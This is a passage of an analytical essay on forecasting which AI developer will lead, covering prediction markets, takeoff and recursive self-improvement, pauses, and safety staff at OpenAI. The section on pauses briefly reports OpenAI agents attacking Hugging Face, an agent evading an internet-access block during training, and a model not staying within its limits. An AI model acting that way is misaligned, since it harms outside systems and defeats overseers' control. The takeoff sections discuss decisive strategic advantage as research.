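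The favourite won all three settled questions. If the odds were exactly right, that would happen about 23% of the time, so the results are compatible with good forecasting but too few to establish it. Two of the three forecasts also covered less than a month, so traders mainly had to judge whether a known leader would be overtaken in that time.

Even forecasting the leader one month ahead is difficult. Google had the top model at the end of December 2025, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, and led Arena again at the end of January. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and had the top model at the end of that month, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*, a question on which people traded $22.5 million. Anthropic then led at the end of August and of September, and Google at the end of October and in the last full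 week of November. Predicting that the previous month's leader would stay ahead would have been right for three of these five pairs of consecutive months. In the other two, a rival released a new model within days of the start of the second month.

Skill in these markets is therefore mostly a matter of knowing release dates, and the people who know them best work at the developers. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that companies were scrambling to stop staff from betting with confidential information. Such bets would make prices more accurate for a few weeks ahead, but they could do little for a three-year forecast because nobody at the companies knows the release schedule for 2029.

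Prices for later dates are based on very little trading. In Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, traders in June gave Anthropic 67%, Google 15%, OpenAI 11% and xAI 2.5%. They had traded $11,618 across 15 companies, against $8 million on the end-of-June question. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed prices on 29 July of 12 cents for Google, 9 for OpenAI and 3 for xAI. It recorded only $194 of trading on the OpenAI contract, so one person could have moved that price with a small sum.

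By late November, Google's models held the top three places on Arena. Anthropic would need either a new model or a sharp change in the votes to win on 31 December. If Google stays in front, traders will have given the eventual winner about a one-in-seven chance in June.

They had done better on a looser question. In May, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* put Google's chance of being first at some point by the end of the year at 77%, and Google was first in October. OpenAI was at 41% and xAI at 21%. Alibaba was at 9%, but nobody had traded its contract, so some of these numbers are placeholders.

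Kalshi, another prediction market, has a contract that may be more relevant to safety researchers. It pays out on which company's model has the best average coding score on LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions change periodically so that models can't memorise the answers. In August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 85.99 to 83.94, and the contract's price implied an almost 60% chance that Anthropic would win. A panel of eight, which 商傳媒 describes as experts, gave Anthropic a median chance of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of them noted that OpenAI had not yet released a version of GPT-5.6 specialised for coding.

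The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi does not list, in which case every contract would pay nothing. The outcome will not be known until 31 December, and one result will not settle whether the traders or the panel forecast better. But they differed by about 25 points on a four-month forecast about a single benchmark, which shows how much room there is for reasonable disagreement.

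### How wide the probabilities should be

The leader is uncertain partly because rankings depend on the measure used, and measures change. On 4 September Claude Fable 5.1 led the Artificial Analysis index alone, but after Artificial Analysis revised the index three days later, the same model tied with GPT-6 Astra. In late November Fable 5.2 led at its highest setting, but at a more reasonable one "everyone is tied at 62", according to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Unreleased models add to the uncertainty, as does timing, since AI research could become automated in one year or in five.

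These are reasonable probabilities for having the most capable model, released or not, on a broad set of hard tests:

| Developer | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% |
| Anybody else | 10% | 20% |

These chances are judgements, and a careful person could move any of the first three by ten points. OpenAI has the highest chance one year ahead because it has led Epoch's index so much of the time. Its chance is much lower than the 74% that "always OpenAI" scored because that rule relies partly on hindsight, revisions to the index have changed some of its past leaders, and other measures often put another developer first. Anthropic and Google have both led at least one major measure since September. The one-year chances are close to the illustrative ones used in the earlier comparison of safety staffing,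 so its conclusions hold up reasonably well with these numbers.

What we know about today's companies is less useful for forecasting three years ahead. Google's chance of leading rises because its computing power and money are likely to last. Everybody else gets 20%, even though no other developer has led Epoch's index in its September edition, because on 1 September 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all within about 7.3 points of the leader, or roughly six months of progress. Moonshot's was slightly ahead of Google's. Anthropic went from its first public model to first place in under a year, and a company that doesn't exist yet could have much longer than that to do the same.

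A researcher who gives one developer an 80% chance should have a track record that supports it. Someone who is right half the time has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 forecasts right, while someone who is right 80% of the time would manage it in about four cases out of five. Twenty independent forecasts would therefore be a fair test, but at one a year they would take until the 2040s. Monthly market prices could supply 20 results in less than two years, though they would only show skill at forecasting a month ahead.

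A change in the race could justify a narrower spread sooner. The largest margin in the half-yearly table disappeared in three months, so a lead would have to be clearly larger than 7.5 points, appear on several hard tests at once, and last longer than GPT-4's 352 days. Evaluators with access to several developers' unreleased models would also have to confirm that no rival was about to close the gap. Until then, anyone who plans a career around a single likely leader is more likely than not to pick the wrong one.

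## Would a fast takeoff fix one developer in the lead?

The developer in first place on Epoch's index has changed about ten times since 2023, but people did most of the AI research in those years. Once AI systems do the research, the developer with the best models will also have the best researchers. Whoever is ahead at that point might stay ahead, and safety researchers at other companies could not assume the lead would change again.

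### The argument that a lead would last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that the first project in past technology races usually led the second by a few months to a few years. He therefore expects one project to finish alone if takeoff takes days or weeks, but thinks that if it takes months, either one project or several could finish. A project that finishes alone might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world.

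Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff. He started from Christiano's suggestion that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In that era, he thought, a country 30 years ahead of the others could have conquered them all. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and he thought such leads were common in technology. He put the chance that a single project would gain such power at 30% or more.

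Kokotajlo reasoned that leading companies would hoard their discoveries. Every project can build on public research, but only the leader can also build on the leader's secrets, so its stock of ideas grows fastest. He didn't expect leaks to speed up along with the research, because the people and institutions that leak would be much the same as now. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

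In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared two developers that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. If most of the leader's progress comes from public research, which helps its rivals equally, its lead in months shrinks as research speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that one project is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage when many projects share in the progress, though he still thought this was more likely than it had been in the past.

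### How a two-month lead grows

Suppose the leader takes four months to double its capability, and each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 months. No company could keep doubling its capability forever, so some limit on chips, energy or ideas would have to stop it before then.

A rival follows the same path two months later. When the leader completes its *n*th doubling, the rival is log(1 + 0.1 × 1.25ⁿ)/log 1.25 doublings behind. The next table converts this gap into how many times more capable the leader is, and also covers the cases where every doubling takes four months or each takes 1.25 times as long as the last.

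| Doublings the leader has completed | Month reached, if doublings speed up | Leader's advantage, if doublings speed up | Advantage, if doubling time is constant | Advantage, if doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 13.4 | 2.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 17.9 | 7.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.04 times |
| 15 | 19.3 | 65 times | 1.4 times | 1.01 times |

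The rival is two months behind in every row, so even an advantage of 7.7 times would disappear if the leader stopped for two months. While the leader keeps going, a bigger advantage makes it harder for the rival to catch up through a single discovery. A breakthrough worth one extra doubling would put the rival ahead just after the leader's first doubling. It would not be enough after the fifth, when the rival is 1.2 doublings behind, or after the tenth, when it is almost three behind.

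The rival could also overtake by being consistently faster. If each of its doublings took 15% less time than the leader's, it would catch up after about 13 months, whether or not the doublings were speeding up. If they took 5% less time, it would need 40 months. It could still catch up if the doubling time stayed constant, but if doublings sped up, the takeoff would be over by month 20. On these numbers, acceleration prevents any rival less than 10% faster from catching up before the takeoff ends.

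When progress is faster, a lead of the same size also equals fewer months of progress. GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 4.5 points in September equalled nearly four months of progress at 14 points a year. If the whole industry improved twice as fast, the same lead would equal about two months.

### Can the loop keep itself going?

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the fullest case that AI could keep speeding up its own development. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, argued that AI systems doing AI research could improve AI software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating even without more chips. Two obstacles they considered are that training a model from scratch takes months and that testing new ideas often takes a lot of computing power. They found possible ways round both, though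 nobody has shown that these would work at the necessary scale.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expected an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one country or company, because a developer could run it on chips it already had. They expected an explosion that also relied on AI improving chip technology and chip production to be spread across many countries and industries.

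In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out when the loop would sustain itself. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if making algorithms 1% better raises the rate at which they improve by more than 1%, which means an elasticity above one. If capability in the example means the efficiency of algorithms, and each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the elasticity is about 1.32, because 2^(1 − 1.32) is about 0.8.

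Their rough estimate uses Epoch's index. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, so they assume that 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. Judging from past models, this gain would add about one point to the index (15% of 6.5 points). If each extra point raised research effort by 15%, every point gained would produce another, and progress would sustain itself.

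Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an extra point has recently raised research productivity by only about 9%. Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, which is about 9% a point. At that rate, each point gained leads to less than 0.6 of another, so the effect dies out. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true feedback is probably weaker. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback is getting stronger.

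The conclusion depends on how quickly algorithms are improving. The paper uses a 2024 estimate that they become three times as efficient each year, but it also cites a 2026 estimate of ten times for the whole development process. With the newer figure and the other numbers unchanged, each point leads to about 1.2 more, enough to sustain the acceleration. A more realistic estimate of staff productivity could bring the result back below one, so the calculation does not settle whether the loop can already sustain the acceleration.

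In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered several reasons it might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, but found none overwhelming.

Developers cannot tell from the speed of progress alone whether AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases, to compare the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In that model, AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up, and it can be fast without being self-amplifying. Developers may therefore not know the critical period has begun until some of it has passed.

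### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index rates each type of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), and no work was at AL5. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction.

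Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to 胡 (2026), in *AI正自主制造下一代AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that the rater may therefore share the weaknesses of the model it rates. Anthropic also warned that nobody can use the figures to rank developers, because developers have no common method yet.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents finish real research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. OpenAI still described people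 as central to its research.

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI help has made a developer faster overall. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate of roughly twice the earlier pace is above Anthropic's own September figure of at least 1.5 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz pointed out that the speed-up is much harder to see in released models alone.

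The baseline may exaggerate the speed-up because progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledged in the findings reported by Infobae. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It found no clear obstacle that would stop progress over the next year, but it was not confident in this finding because its view of possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

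In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less, because some steps still depend on people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of the code had become the constraint. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

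These systems will probably get harder to measure. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure in public models.

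So far, faster research has not fixed anyone in the lead. Google and Anthropic each took first place on a major ranking in October and November 2026, while METR was reporting that Anthropic's pace had doubled. But AI still mainly assists people, and OpenAI's research is also becoming more automated, so Anthropic's advantage may be small. These months are only weak evidence about a takeoff in which AI does nearly all the work.

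### How rivals could keep up

Rivals can catch up by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff, stealing its secrets, or studying its products. The gap between American and Chinese models suggests that this works. Chinese models have trailed by an average of about seven months since 2023, although the frontier went from gaining about six points a year to about 14. If the lag stays roughly the same while progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows. The data fit this pattern only roughly, because the lag has varied a lot.

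Copying could get harder in a takeoff. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" and keep their discoveries to themselves. A developer that relied on AIs to do its research would also have fewer people who knew its secrets, and it might stop hiring from rivals. A commenter on his review suggested that if research sped up much more than spying and leaking did, the leader could hoard more ideas between leaks. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would be enough.

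A shortage of computing power could slow the leader more than a shortage of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. If AI researchers had more good ideas than they could test, better models would help the leader only a little, and progress would depend mostly on chips. The developer with the most chips, which at the end of 2025 was probably Google DeepMind, might then overtake the leader.

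Economists in the 1980s studied a similar problem, whether a company that dominates a market will also make the next big invention in it. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that it often will. Suppose a monopolist would earn 12 with a new technology, but if a newcomer got it and the two competed, the monopolist would earn only 4 and the newcomer 5. The monopolist would pay up to 8 to get the technology first and the newcomer only up to 5, so the monopolist would outbid it. The same is true whenever one company alone can earn more than two competitors would earn together.

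Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite result in 1983 by assuming that nobody knows when research will succeed. In her model, spending more brings a discovery sooner on average, and a big enough discovery gives the winner the whole market. The winner gains the value of that market minus the value of its present position. If the market is worth 100, the leader's present position 60 and the challenger's 20, the leader would gain 40 by winning and the challenger 80. The challenger therefore spends more on research and is more likely to win.

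Reinganum's assumptions fit AI better in some ways, since AI research is uncertain and a takeoff could transform the market. But in her model, the leader holds back partly because a new product would replace its old one. AI developers don't seem to mind this much, since OpenAI displaced its own top model eight times on Epoch's index. Both economic models also assume that the leader and the challenger have equally good research methods, whereas the leader in a takeoff would have better AIs doing its research. Reinganum's result implies that followers have a reason to try harder, but the extra effort may not make them 10% faster.

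### Pauses and suspensions

A developer can lose its lead by pausing work, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in a training run got past a block on internet access, the company paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

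It is hard to tell how far the pauses set OpenAI back. It regained first place on Epoch's index in early September, soon after the August pause, but with a model it had already trained. Google then took the lead on Arena, and Anthropic took it on the Artificial Analysis index, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Google and Anthropic might have taken those leads even without the pauses.

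A pause would set the leader back much further in a fast takeoff. At the 2026 rate of 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on Epoch's index. In the example with accelerating doublings, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days, so a two-week pause then would set the leader back nearly a full doubling. A leader two months ahead could stop for two months before a rival that kept going caught up. This is one reason Anthropic's safety policy makes the company's willingness to pause depend on having a significant lead.

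Governments can also interrupt a lead, as American export controls did when they kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for most of June 2026. Such an order doesn't necessarily stop a company from using its model for research, so it might change which company has the best public model without changing which is closest to automating AI research. To stop a takeoff, a government would also have to restrict training or internal use.

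### An agreed slowdown

Anthropic argued in June that if one developer paused alone, the only result would be a different leader, according to The Next Web. It proposed that developers in several countries slow down together, with a way to check that all of them were doing so. Amodei called for a slowdown again in September. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Mark Zuckerberg preferred that companies rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

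An agreement to slow or stop AI development could preserve the lead or erase it, depending on its terms. If every developer halved its speed, a rival two months behind would need four months to reach the leader's present level, and the order would stay the same. If they all agreed to stop at a certain level of capability, the rival would reach it two months after the leader, and the lead would disappear. Developers might then spend the time on work the agreement didn't cover, such as buying chips or improving their methods, and that work could decide who was ahead when the agreement ended.

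Developers could also agree to spend more of their computing power on safety, which would slow the race without stopping it. Anthropic considers computing power one of the easier things for outsiders to verify. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety. If every developer raised that share from 6% to 30%, the computing power left for other research would fall by about a quarter. Safety researchers would also have much more computing power, whichever company employed them.

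### Merging projects

Rivals might combine to catch a leader that none of them could catch alone. Kokotajlo thought pooling AI research would be harder for companies than agreeing on trade is for countries, because progress depends heavily on a few talented people working closely together. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would amount to one large project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

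Suppose the leader had 25% of the world's AI computing power and two rivals each had 20%. If the rivals merged, they would have 1.6 times as much as the leader. If that made their research 15% faster than the leader's, and they were two months behind, they would catch up after about 15 months. That would be soon enough in the 20-month example, but not if the merger took half a year.

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind suggests such delays are likely. Google announced its first Gemini model in December 2023, almost eight months after the merger, and did not lead Epoch's index until March 2025. Brain and DeepMind already belonged to the same company, so rival companies or governments would probably need longer to agree on who was in charge, what to share and whose models to keep.

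## What a wrong bet costs

Safety researchers who back the wrong developer before a fast takeoff may have no time to correct the mistake. In a slow takeoff, they might lose only the months it takes to switch. They can also pick the right developer and still have no influence because its managers ignore them. The two best-documented cases of this happened at OpenAI.

### Who bears the costs

Some of the costs fall on the researcher, and others on everyone whom the leader's systems could harm.

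| Cost | Who bears it | If the developer doesn't lead | If it leads but ignores its safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence on the most important system | Everyone | Yes, unless the leader adopts the work | Yes |
| A leader with few safety staff | Everyone | Yes | Not at first, but staff may resign |
| Time lost in moving | Both | Yes, for those who move | Yes, for those who resign |
| Lost pay | Researcher | Shares may be worth less | Leavers may give up valuable shares |
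| Damaged reputation | Researcher | Probably slight | Possibly serious if the developer causes a disaster |

Critics add that anyone who joins a developer also strengthens it, which is a cost to everyone whether or not the bet succeeds.

Backing a developer that didn't lead has not been expensive for researchers so far. Anthropic was behind OpenAI on Epoch's index for most of the period from 2023 to 2026, and its stock market listing still made most of its staff millionaires. Backing the wrong developer hasn't always wasted researchers' work either. DeepMind's safety researchers spent years at a company that rarely led the index, but some of them helped invent learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT.

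One researcher's wrong guess usually does little harm to everyone else, but the same mistake made by many researchers can do a lot. Suppose 40 safety researchers would have joined the eventual leader if they had forecast correctly, and the value of their team's work grows with the logarithm of its size. Losing 20 of them would then do about 27 times as much harm as losing one, because each departure matters more as the team shrinks.

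Researchers can also misjudge whether an employer will listen, which can do as much harm as a bad forecast. The earlier one-year estimates put the chance of leading at 40% for OpenAI and 30% for Anthropic. If a researcher's advice matters only when the employer both leads and acts on it, and Anthropic would act on it 80% of the time, advice given at Anthropic has a 24% chance of mattering. OpenAI would have to act on the same advice at least 60% of the time to be as good a choice.

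### Open Philanthropy's board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on large-scale risks, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other director for overseeing its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the grant itself (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). It wanted to work closely with one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI and already advancing the field, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future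 policy problems and high-quality basic research.

This was a good forecast. OpenAI was 15 months old, DeepMind had beaten Lee Sedol a year earlier, and GPT-4 was six years away.

The bet on OpenAI was also expensive by the standards of the field. That October, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on AI risk for much longer (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017). OpenAI's grant was eight times as large. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the grant's main benefit to OpenAI was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

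Personal ties complicated the arrangement from the start. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. By the time Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the Amodeis had left to found Anthropic, a rival company, and Daniela, now his wife, was its president.

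The foundation had planned to ask after three years whether its involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI reduce the risks from AI. There seems to be no public answer, and a full one is unlikely because directors owe a company confidentiality. Karnofsky may have changed decisions that outsiders never heard about.

By November 2023, Open Philanthropy no longer had a seat on OpenAI's board. Its closest remaining link was Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former Open Philanthropy employee who had joined the board in 2021. On 17 November, she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and two of the directors who had voted with her then left the board.

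May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI helps explain why the board's legal power had so little effect. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, said Altman had been deceptive at times and had created "chaos". But she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller explanation, because she feared the company would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors had not won over even a senior executive who shared some of their complaints.

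Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had been extremely concerned about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink, so she is not a neutral witness. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman both suggested in testimony that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026), but that verdict does not settle whether each witness was right.

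In 2023, OpenAI's directors had enough votes to remove the chief executive. But the decision could not last without the support of staff and investors, who could take their work and money elsewhere. Safety researchers inside a company have less formal power than directors, so they depend even more on whether colleagues and managers agree with them.

### The superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. OpenAI led Epoch's index for all but 40 days of the team's existence, so by that measure it was the right company to back.

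*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. The team got a much smaller allocation in OpenAI's regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of the six told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The promise could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Without knowing which, the team would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise.

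Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk quickly, because the 20% applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose that amount equalled one year's use and OpenAI's use tripled each year. Over four years, the company would use 40 times that amount (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), so the team's 20% of the original would be 0.5% of the total. That is not far above the 0.3% that Rohin Shah thought a careless company might give ten safety researchers.

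During the board crisis, Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and delivered the news to him. He publicly regretted it but never returned to work at OpenAI. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Five of the sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the crisis, while one said it had been there from the beginning. If the five are right, the attempt to use power in the boardroom weakened the safety researchers' influence elsewhere in the company.

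Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", as Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported. OpenAI then disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members they would get other jobs in the company. Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike and Collin Burns went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work after Leike left.

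There is a case for OpenAI's reorganization. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took seriously the idea that safety researchers could do better inside the main research group than apart from it, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would give safety enough priority. People who work alongside the engineers training a model can influence it more directly than a separate team can. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted to rely more on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future models safe. But moving 25 people to other teams does not replace the computing power they had asked for.

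*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, five months after hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead it. OpenAI said the team still existed. A researcher considering a job there may struggle to find out whether a particular safety team even exists.

### Whether those who left should have stayed

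In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024. Departures on that scale can turn a correct bet into a wrong one, because the leading developer loses the safety researchers who chose it.

Shlegeris's post about ten worried employees, *Ten people on the inside*, prompted one reader to ask whether fewer safety researchers should quit in protest. Another commenter thought that only one or two had, and that none of them had seen staying as a viable option. Others replied that many more than two had left because they thought their company was reckless, even if protest wasn't the main purpose.

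One participant who had left OpenAI said that distrust of its leaders was a significant factor, but its safety policies were not. This person thought it was hard to know which policies a company should adopt, and that many of the policies safety advocates had pushed for were mostly for show. If others who left felt the same, better safety policies alone would not have kept them.

The best argument for leaving is that the safety researchers who left OpenAI knew better than their critics how much good they could do there, and they left anyway. In a 2024 forum thread, *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, a commenter who wanted more safety-conscious people at the company found the resignations alarming for this reason. But people also resign because they are exhausted, and a commenter on Shlegeris's post pointed out that quitting over safety sounds better than quitting over poor performance.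 A resignation is therefore some evidence, though not strong evidence, that staying was futile.

Shlegeris's side replied that staying was still viable for someone who could tolerate an unpleasant workplace and focus on installing safeguards. This fits some jobs better than others. Leike's team needed chips to run experiments on large models, but someone who monitors how a company's own staff use its models needs far less computing power and might have achieved more by staying. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since most of the well-known leavers were researchers and Shlegeris mainly wants people who will install safeguards.

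Leike did not want everyone to follow him. In his last posts he told OpenAI's employees that they could change its culture and that he was counting on them, Goldman reported. People who stay and object also take a risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three researchers who had accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), though OpenAI said it dismissed them for a breach of trust.

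### What people kept

Any developer can still build on the superalignment team's main published result, even though the team no longer exists. In December 2023, the team reported an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as people would have to do with an AI more capable than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and many of those answers were wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 ended up much better than its supervisor, and with an extra training technique it came close to GPT-3.5. It did worse at learning which chatbot answers people prefer.

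Several of the people gained influence elsewhere. Karnofsky, who had held the seat on OpenAI's board, later joined Anthropic and played a large part in the disputed 2026 rewrite of its safety policy. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms helped end them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, is part of Guidelight AI Standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives the group much of the credit for an open letter in summer 2026 that brought AI companies closer to some of their critics. The post also gives a 30% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter, in which case the group had less influence than it seemed.

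These well-known cases probably make a wrong bet look less damaging than it is. Leike had the reputation to get a team at another company. A researcher who spent their first two years out of university on an internal tool at OpenAI might have nothing published to show a new employer, and the press rarely covers such cases.

### How someone could measure the cost

No study seems to have measured what safety researchers lose by backing the wrong developer. One could follow researchers who had offers from at least two developers, recording which they chose and why. Every six months, interviewers would ask them what they had worked on, whether their employer had used it and whether any other developer had. Reviewers who didn't know where each person worked would then judge, from internal documents, whether the researcher had changed a decision about training or releasing a model. Ambitious or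 well-connected researchers may prefer particular companies, and comparing people who had similar offers but chose differently would remove some of that bias.

The field may be too small for a precise answer. Suppose 35% of researchers at the eventual leader changed such a decision, compared with 20% elsewhere. A study would need about 138 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total, 276 people, is about three-quarters of the safety staff Glass.ai counted at four developers in early 2026. Detecting a smaller difference could take more safety staff than those developers have.

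A second study could measure what happens to a developer that loses its safety staff. It could compare OpenAI before and after May 2024 with Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the same period. For each release, it could count the weeks of testing beforehand, the dangerous abilities tested, and the serious faults that users found later. Other things changed at OpenAI then, including the release of GPT-4o in the week Leike resigned, so one event at one company would be weak evidence. Repeating the comparison for other departures would help, provided the companies opened their testing records.
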